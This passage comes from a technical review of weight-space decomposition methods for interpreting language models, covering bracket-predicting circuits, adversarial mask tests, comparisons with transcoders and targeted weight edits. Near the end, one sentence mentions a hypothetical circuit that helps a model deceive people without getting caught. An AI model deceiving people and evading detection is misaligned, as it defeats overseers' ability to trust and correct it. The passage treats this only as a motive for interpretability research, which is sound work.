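Without the output pieces of layer 2, the model still predicts some kind of bracket. The probability of a closing round bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279, and that of a closing square bracket from 0.015 to 0.075. So layer 2 supplies much of the information about which kind of bracket is open. Removing the two neuron pieces has a similar effect. Removing the layer 1 pieces does broader damage, and the model's top prediction becomes the end of the document, with a probability of only 0.056.

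The last three figures in the table show that removing piece 1414 divides the odds of the closing bracket by about 6.4, removing the earlier piece 1560 divides them by 3.8, and removing both divides them by 25, close to the product of the two. If 1560 worked only through 1414, removing both would do no more harm than removing 1414 alone. The two pieces therefore contribute largely independently, even though 1560 also has strong attributions to layer 3 pieces that feed 1414.

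### A component or a circuit

A component that spans layers is a single vector over the weights, which the model uses or leaves idle as a whole. Its pieces are joined because the model needs them at the same tokens, and they don't have to affect one another. In the toy networks with 100 functions, for instance, the pieces for input 42 were in different layers, and each added part of the same output in parallel.

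A circuit consists of separate pieces, with later pieces reading what earlier ones wrote. Each piece still has its own causal importance, and the model may use it in many other circuits, as it does with query piece 316.

In the bracket case, the grouping step joined value piece 102 of layer 1 with value pieces 121 and 484 of layer 2, all of which matter mainly on opening angle brackets. The resulting component has rank at least three and spans two layers. Its pieces seem to work in parallel, since they all read the opening bracket's own position and each layer's attention carries what they write to v. Other pieces are linked in series, with an output piece of layer 1 feeding query piece 279 of layer 2, both at v. A circuit therefore produces the prediction as a whole, and the component supplies part of the information that the circuit carries.

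The evidence that these three pieces form one mechanism is thin. They respond to the same kind of token, so they were not grouped by accident, as rare pieces can be. But two independent mechanisms that both respond to opening angle brackets would also end up in one group. Bushnaq and colleagues do not report removing all three pieces together, or comparing that with removing only the pieces in one layer.

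The grouping step also could not have returned the entire circuit as one component, because it only compares the use of pieces at the same token. The model needs the value pieces at the opening bracket, and the output and neuron pieces three tokens later at v. The program would count no overlap between the value pieces and the others, even if they always worked together. Bushnaq and colleagues give induction heads as another example, since their query and key pieces may never be in use at the same position. Comparing across positions would fix this, but piece 316 would still stay out of a bracket component, because it is used almost entirely elsewhere.

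*Weights Read and Write Features* links pieces without merging them. Its score for a pair of pieces in successive matrices is

average of (g₂ · e₁) × (u₁ · v₂),

where e₁ is how strongly the first piece is writing, g₂ is 1 if the second piece is active and 0 if not, u₁ is the direction the first writes, and v₂ is the direction the second reads. A high score requires the two to be active together and the written direction to line up with the one the second piece reads. Two value pieces in parallel could be active on all the same tokens and still score nothing, if neither reads what the other writes.

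Cao, Pruinelli and Thai applied this to a well-studied task in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They found a piece in layer 3 that detects the repeated name and an induction piece in layer 5. Both feed a mechanism in layer 8 that steers later attention away from that name. These are stages of a circuit, and the method doesn't require joining them into one component.

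### The graph with fourteen pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues also pruned the bracket graph using the fitted importances directly as masks, with no random or adversarial variation. This was an easier test, because the pieces only had to work with those masks. This pruning reduced the graph from 158 pieces to 14.

The small graph is much easier to read. Information passes from the opening bracket through three neuron pieces in layer 0 to value piece 473 in layer 2. From there it passes through two output pieces to the neuron blocks of layers 2 and 3, ending at pieces 1560 and 1414. This path bypasses layer 1's attention. It also bypasses the component that spans two layers, since piece 473 isn't part of that component.

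The small graph predicts the closing bracket correctly with its own masks but fails completely under adversarial masks, so some of the pieces it leaves out matter. For example, when Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the layer 1 output pieces from the 158-piece graph, the probability of the closing bracket stayed at about 1 with the importances as masks but fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks, close to the 0.015 they measured in the full model.

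A small graph can outperform the model it is meant to explain. For "The princess lost", six pieces gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model, but adversarial masks reduced the six-piece probability to below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six pieces are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress the pathways that would predict something else. They think many published circuits share this fault, because researchers often look for small subnetworks without testing them against an adversary.

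However, the graph of 158 pieces may be somewhat too large, because VPD's test is stricter than necessary for pieces that belong together. If pieces 102, 121 and 484 are one mechanism, a fair test would scale all three by the same number, but VPD's adversary can scale each separately.

### Decomposing for a chosen set of inputs

Tracing one prediction still required a decomposition of the entire model. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only what a model uses on a chosen set of inputs, the target data. Everything else in each matrix goes into a catch-all component, which can have full rank and nobody tries to interpret.

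The catch-all has the same formula as VPD's remainder, but the adversary can remove it only on target data, whereas VPD's remainder has to be removable on every input. The pieces must therefore reproduce the model's output on target data by themselves. On ordinary text, the catch-all always stays fully on. The importance penalty applies to the pieces on both kinds of text but not to the catch-all, so the penalty is lowest when mechanisms that the model never uses on target data stay in the catch-all.

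Ordinary text is needed because target data alone doesn't constrain the pieces enough. If the target inputs have no activation along some direction, a piece can have arbitrary weights along it without affecting the result. Removing that piece could disrupt the model on other text.

The target data can also change the apparent rank of a mechanism. Vigouroux and Sharkey returned to the toy model with five features and a two-dimensional identity map. With one feature as the target, they found a single rank-one piece that returns that feature's direction unchanged. With three features as the target, they recovered the full rank-two identity map from the same network.

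Narrow data can also merge separate mechanisms. Suppose two pieces in one matrix write (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their readings are always 2 and 1 on the target data. Their combined output is then always (2, 1), so one rank-one piece can replace both. The grouping step in VPD would record such a pair as a rank-two component, but here the second rank disappears during training. With only "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" as targets, Vigouroux and Sharkey found 77 pieces in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same two prompts. They recommend choosing target data varied enough to separate the mechanisms of interest, much as Filan and Sharkey concluded about the car.

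A broader target was CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This decomposition took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and returned 1,638 pieces instead of 9,972. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a model made of these pieces alone. On CSS, its predictions were fairly close to the original model's (KL divergence of about 0.6). On every other language they tried, the divergence was at least 2, and the model made of pieces tended to repeat one word, "the" for English and "count" for Python.

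Many of the 1,638 pieces in this submodel also work on other text, so the submodel is not a component for CSS, and deleting all 1,638 would damage much more than the model's handling of CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead looked for pieces that the model uses often on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One helps to predict units such as "px" after a number, and another matters for indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing either one made the model worse at CSS and left its behaviour on other languages unchanged.

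Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied the method to a twelve-layer model, using the same two import prompts. Some pieces mattered for only one of the prompts, and deleting them removed that prompt's completion, "np" or "pd", with almost no effect on other text. They then chose two pieces in a value matrix and two in a neuron matrix of the same layer, and swapped the directions that the two pieces in each matrix write. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The link between a package and its abbreviation therefore involves pieces in more than one matrix, though they did not join these pieces into a component.

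The catch-all can hide mechanisms that the model does use on the target data. If two mechanisms can each do a job alone, the importance penalty favours keeping one and leaving the other in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network with two attention layers that could each copy a number, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicate pieces. To look for the same problem elsewhere, they compared the effects of removing a piece from the full model and from the extracted circuit. If the catch-all holds a substitute, the removal should do little harm in the full model and much more in the circuit. A few pieces in the CSS decomposition behaved this way, so the 1,638 pieces may be enough to predict CSS without including everything the model uses to predict it.

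## Tests of whether the components belong to the network

The pieces that reproduce a model's output on some text may leave out mechanisms the model also uses there, as the CSS example suggests. They may even be unrelated to how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case that a good definition of a component has to rule out.

### One component for every input

For each input x in the training data, someone could invent a weight vector that gives the right output on x, and assign it an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. These vectors won't add up to the network's weights, so the decomposition also needs a remainder equal to the difference, with an importance of 0 everywhere. It then has the correct sum, needs only one component per input, and reproduces every output in the training data. But it is only a lookup table that someone could write without studying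 how the network works, and it wouldn't predict what the network does on a new input.

The problem appears even in a network with two weights, which multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, so the output is six times the input. With three training inputs, the invented components could be (1, 6), (6, 1) and (−2, −3), since each pair also multiplies to 6. They add up to (5, 4), so the remainder is (−3, −1). Each component gives the right answer on its own input, but none multiplies by 2 and then by 3 as the network does.

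The lookup table fails the requirement that unneeded components can be removed in any combination, because leaving an idle component on changes the output. The first two components together make (7, 7), which multiplies the input by 49. The first component and the remainder make (−2, 5), which multiplies it by −10. The decomposition that passes has a single component, (2, 3), which every input needs. Random masks would expose errors this large, so the adversary is needed only for less obvious faults.

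### Combining explanations

The same requirement makes it possible to combine explanations of single inputs. Let S₁ be the set of components that input x₁ needs and S₂ the set that x₂ needs, and write f(x | S) for the output when only the components in S are present. Keeping everything in either set is one of the removals that x₁ must tolerate, because all of S₁ is still there. The same goes for x₂. So

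f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂).

Researchers could then go from explaining single prompts to explaining a kind of task, such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model. The lookup table doesn't allow this, because combining its explanations of two inputs produces a network that gets both wrong.

All of this depends on parameter linearity, the assumption that mechanisms add up in weight space. Braun and colleagues need it because they want to partly or fully remove unneeded mechanisms, one by one and in any order, without changing the output.

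One critic of SPD doubted the assumption, arguing that if superposition means that several computations share the same weights, the separate circuits' weights should add up to more than the network's. For example, two computations that both rely on a weight of 1 would together need 2. One of the method's developers replied that the circuits' weights add up to the network's in the known mathematical constructions of circuits in superposition, and that attempts to find a general scheme without this property had failed. A network can't have more independent circuits than weights, even though a layer can hold more directions than it has dimensions. A weight that two computations both use in full could also be its own component, needed whenever either computation runs.

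These arguments are about what networks can contain. For a trained language model, the evidence for linearity is how well a decomposition that assumes linearity performs in tests.

### What the language model loses

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the four-layer model predicts text under several kinds of mask, including masks that keep only the roughly 205 components needed per token, out of 9,972 live ones. They also compared each result with earlier stages of the model's training to find how much of the training compute was enough to reach the same loss.

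| Pieces kept | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, with the others scaled at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| All pieces, scaled by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Dropping 98% of the pieces at each token raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which means that the probability of the correct next token is about a fifth lower on average. That is a modest drop for removing so many pieces, but together they still contribute something useful. If they did nothing, the loss would be the same whether they were kept, scaled at random or removed. Scaling them at random, which leaves them partly on, gives a loss 0.1 lower than removing them.

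The compute figures look much worse than the losses because the model learned slowly towards the end of training. Even a rise of 0.01 in the loss corresponds to the last 18% of the compute. By the same measure, the large GPT-4 autoencoder recovered about 10% of the compute with only one layer replaced, while VPD recovers 8% to 27% with all 24 matrices decomposed. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, this comparison assumes that both models were about equally far along in their training for their size.

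The adversarial results are weaker. Bushnaq and colleagues gave an adversary 128 passages of text and let it adjust the masks on unneeded pieces, with the same settings for every passage. The divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's depended heavily on how many steps the adversary took:

| Adversarial steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
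| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of about 8. With 160 steps, the adversary makes the model far worse than random guessing, using only pieces that the decomposition marks as unneeded.

### How much robustness to ask for

An unlimited adversary can exploit the noise from idle circuits, so complete robustness would be the wrong goal. In the earlier example of 1,000 cancelling pieces, a random mask has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of moving the output even a tenth as much as a perfect adversary can.

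Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a practical standard instead, based on which removals people are likely to perform and on what data. For example, someone might try to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the pieces that matter only in biology texts. That set of pieces is very unlikely to match the random noise on a text about something else. Even if it did on one text, removing those pieces would probably do no harm on others. Bushnaq and colleagues grant that idle circuits take a slight part in the computation, so a description without them is mostly but not perfectly faithful.

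Noise may not explain the whole failure, though, because the adversary had to use one setting for all 128 passages. It would help to know whether the worst masks for one set of passages also ruin others. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much higher robustness is possible and aren't sure that the current decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations.

A looser standard is also safer for a single edit than for combining explanations. Combining thousands of explanations means keeping large sets of components that the model needs on other texts, and these sets are far from random. Bushnaq and colleagues propose having the adversary use sums of such components, taken from other texts in the same batch.

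### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and used each kind to replace all four blocks of neurons at once. Sparsity is hard to compare fairly because a cross-layer latent writes to several layers, while VPD uses two matrices per block, so they measured it in three ways: active units per module, active units per reconstructed block, and total weights in use. By all three measures, VPD raised the model's loss less than the transcoders did at a given sparsity.

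However, VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train to match each block's output. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the comparison with transcoders trained on the final predictions, and VPD's lead disappeared. The best per-layer transcoders then raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

These transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. When transcoders replace several blocks, each can receive either the original model's activations or activations altered by the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when given altered ones, and those trained on altered activations raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when given original ones. This suggests that the latter had partly learned to correct one another's errors instead of imitating the blocks. The loss increase with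 VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both tests, and also when only one block was replaced at a time.

Bushnaq and colleagues think VPD's loss is somewhat higher because VPD is faithful to the model. A method that was just worse at reconstruction would also have a higher loss, so VPD's stability is better evidence of faithfulness. Some of that stability comes from VPD's training, which masks random selections of matrices and so resembles both tests. VPD's structure also contributes, because any combination of its pieces is a possible setting of the original model's weights, whereas a transcoder has a wider layer and can compute things that the original block can't.

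To compare how interpretable the units are, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a judge model several examples on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD's components scored about as well as ordinary transcoders, and better than transcoders trained on final predictions, but only when the team ignored importances below 0.1. They argue that the cutoff is justified because dropping those small importances changes the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

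### More capacity and different starting points

To test for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the number of pieces in their main run. The number of pieces active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This threshold is why the count differs from the figure of 9,972.) Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. By contrast, transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

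This is strong evidence that VPD doesn't add pieces just because it has room for them. In a second test, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for units in a small dictionary whose output directions matched those of more than one unit in a larger dictionary, with a cosine above 0.5. In the per-layer transcoders, 57% of the small dictionary's latents had more than one match, compared with only 2.7% of pieces in VPD. This result is harder to interpret, because VPD's pieces often fail to match even one piece in another run, and a piece with no match can't have several.

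When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the main VPD decomposition from different random starting points, the average cosine between a component and its closest match was 0.48 for the direction it writes and 0.52 for the direction it reads. Untrained components scored about 0.13 on both. Ordinary transcoders matched much more closely across runs, at 0.81 for per-layer and 0.61 for cross-layer ones, but those trained on final predictions reached only 0.44 and 0.35. The cosine between two whole rank-one components is the product of their read and write cosines, and it averaged 0.28 for VPD.

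Some of this disagreement is harmless, because different runs can divide a mechanism with several dimensions in different ways, as with the identity map. That can't be the only reason, because grouping the pieces into components raised the similarity only to 0.32. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe another possible cause, drift, in which the query and key pieces in an attention layer may write slightly different directions from the original model's but still match each other. Mixing decomposed matrices with original ones during training should prevent this, since a changed query must still work with the original key. In their own decompositions, though, the directions written by query and key pieces agreed less well than the rest.

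Their targeted method gave more consistent results on its two import prompts. Two runs on the four-layer model found pieces that were similar, especially in the directions those pieces read. Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the model for each prompt alone. Of the 77 pieces found for both prompts together, 69 had a strong match in these separate runs: 18 only in the "numpy" run, 19 only in the "pandas" run and 32 in both. However, two short prompts are a much easier case than the whole Pile.

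Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network must have a single correct decomposition. There may be a range of equally good ones that would all pass the removal test. If so, passing would show that a set of pieces describes the network accurately, but not that the network is made of those pieces and no others.

### Objections to what the method can find

The critic who questioned parameter linearity also argued that SPD's sum requirement prevents it from discovering anything. SPD keeps a linear map in one component if the map is applied to more features than it has dimensions. If there are fewer features, SPD can split the map along them, which the critic regarded as trivial. The network with 100 functions seemed to confirm this, because SPD left its output matrix, the one that would be interesting to understand, in a single component.

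The developer replied that this describes a matrix the network uses for only one global linear operation. If a nonlinear step follows and isn't always switched on, different parts of the matrix can matter on different inputs, and SPD can separate them, as with the five pieces of the rank-two matrix in the toy model of superposition. The developer conceded that the network with 100 functions was a poorer test than the team had hoped.

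The critic also believed that SPD could never find more pieces in a matrix than the length of its longer side. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) designed SPD to allow more pieces than the matrix's rank, and it finds more in the toy results, but never more than the longer side. The developer saw no reason for such a limit and reported a preliminary result with far more live pieces than that in one matrix of a tiny language model. The 67-million-parameter model doesn't settle the question, because it averages 416 live pieces per matrix and the shorter side of every matrix is 768.

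A more serious version of the objection is that SPD should find little in any of the matrices that write the neurons' results back to the residual stream. The critic expected this because, in a transformer, the stream carries those results directly to the output. The developer answered that when circuits are in superposition, the least noisy option is often to use such a matrix as one global map, and a good method should then report it as one map. But the strong form of the prediction was wrong, because VPD did split these matrices in the language model, and some of the resulting pieces specialise in closing brackets and others in emoticons.

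A reader of the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues objected that the circuits most worth understanding might be active on many tokens, especially after further training. The reader gave the example of a circuit that helps a model deceive people without getting caught. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that VPD had found the two attention pieces, which are in use almost everywhere, and that separating two frequently used circuits should lower VPD's training loss unless the two are always active together. It is unknown whether training would separate such circuits in practice.

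Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that their method searches for a short list of the weights in use, while people want a short description of the computation, including what happens at each nonlinear step. A graph like the one for the bracket shows which pieces influence which others, but not how a neuron combines the inputs it gets from several pieces, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. Their first look at the neurons suggests that the pieces interact more simply there than they might have, but this is far from conclusive.

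### An outside test on larger models

The least favourable results come from *Weights Read and Write Features*. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai applied VPD and their own method, ASPD, to one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. They trained each decomposition on two billion tokens and kept an average of 32 pieces active.

They used the same kind of odd-one-out test, in which guessing scores 0.20. They also tested edits by choosing a direction in the activations, deleting the components with the strongest effect on it from the weights, and comparing the change along that direction with the change along others. A ratio of 1 means the edit was no more precise than deleting the same number of random components.

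| Model | VPD, odd-one-out score | ASPD, odd-one-out score | VPD, edit ratio | ASPD, edit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

In the two larger models, VPD's pieces were no more coherent than chance. Ignoring importances below 0.1 had helped in the small model but made little difference in the larger ones. In Gemma, VPD's pieces also tended to be active on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44 compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

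These results don't prove that VPD can't work at this size, since the test comes from the developers of a rival method and VPD is difficult to tune. The edit test also favors methods that tie each piece to an activation feature, because it measures success by the directions a sparse autoencoder finds. But the odd-one-out test doesn't have this bias, and Bushnaq and colleagues used it too. The results count against the claim in their announcement that the approach is more or less ready for models that people care about.

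Cao, Pruinelli and Thai blame the training signal, which for VPD comes from the model's final output and passes back through all the later layers. Their evidence is mixed. When they also trained VPD to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, its odd-one-out scores rose only to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24. VPD also did best on the matrix in GPT-2 small, though that matrix has eleven layers after it, about as many as the one in Gemma.

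ASPD, however, solves a different problem because it drops both the sum requirement and the removal requirement. When Cao, Pruinelli and Thai added these requirements to a transcoder-like version of their method, most scores fell, so the requirements may make pieces harder to interpret. But a high coherence score can't replace them, because splitting the toy model's identity map into five pieces, one for each feature, would give five very coherent pieces even though the layer doesn't work that way.

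### Editing the weights

If a piece really is part of the model, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. They found six pieces in layer 2 that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but rarely on the same character elsewhere. They took one of these pieces and replaced the direction it writes, U, with

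−α · u_o / ‖u_o‖,

where u_o is the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. (The minus sign is there because the piece's reading is negative on emoticons.) The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters for the same matrix. A LoRA adapter is a small low-rank matrix that is fitted by ordinary training and added to the existing weights. With 947 training examples, the adapters had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. With 10 examples, they still had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. VPD helped the adapters somewhat, because the researchers used the piece's importance to choose the training examples. On the other hand, the researchers picked a task for which the model had specialised pieces. They also used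 the first editing method they tried.

In a later experiment at Goodfire, a researcher tried to destroy the same model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The researcher kept the components fixed and trained only the strength of 16 that seemed related to German. When there was little German text to train on, this method damaged English less than LoRA adapters did, but with enough text the adapters did better. Both methods often also ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian, because the training was set up to protect only English.

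One possible reason is that most of the 16 pieces were labelled as responding to foreign languages in general, and only one to German alone. Training just the strength of that one piece reduced German predictions to the level of random guessing after about four tokens of German text, with almost no damage to English. LoRA adapters on all the matrices needed about 32 tokens. French and Spanish predictions were nearly unaffected, but Italian ones still got worse. The piece turned out to respond to Italian as well, so its label was wrong.

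The figure of four tokens understates the data used, since the decomposition and the labels had already used plenty of German text. The best edit also reversed the piece's sign. Its side effects were mild, but VPD doesn't guarantee this, because its masks only range from 0 to 1 and its training never tests a sign reversal. It isn't clear how a sparse autoencoder would do on the same task. When a reader asked, the researcher replied that there is no obvious equivalent, because an autoencoder's directions aren't directions in the weights.

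Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap of "np" and "pd" is a stricter test, because training does not prepare the pieces to have their outputs exchanged. They also picked two pairs of pieces in advance and tried no others. Predictions on most other text hardly changed, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

As a control, they also decomposed the twelve-layer model on the two import prompts alone, without the catch-all component. The resulting components reproduced both completions correctly, but deleting them badly damaged the model's predictions on other text.
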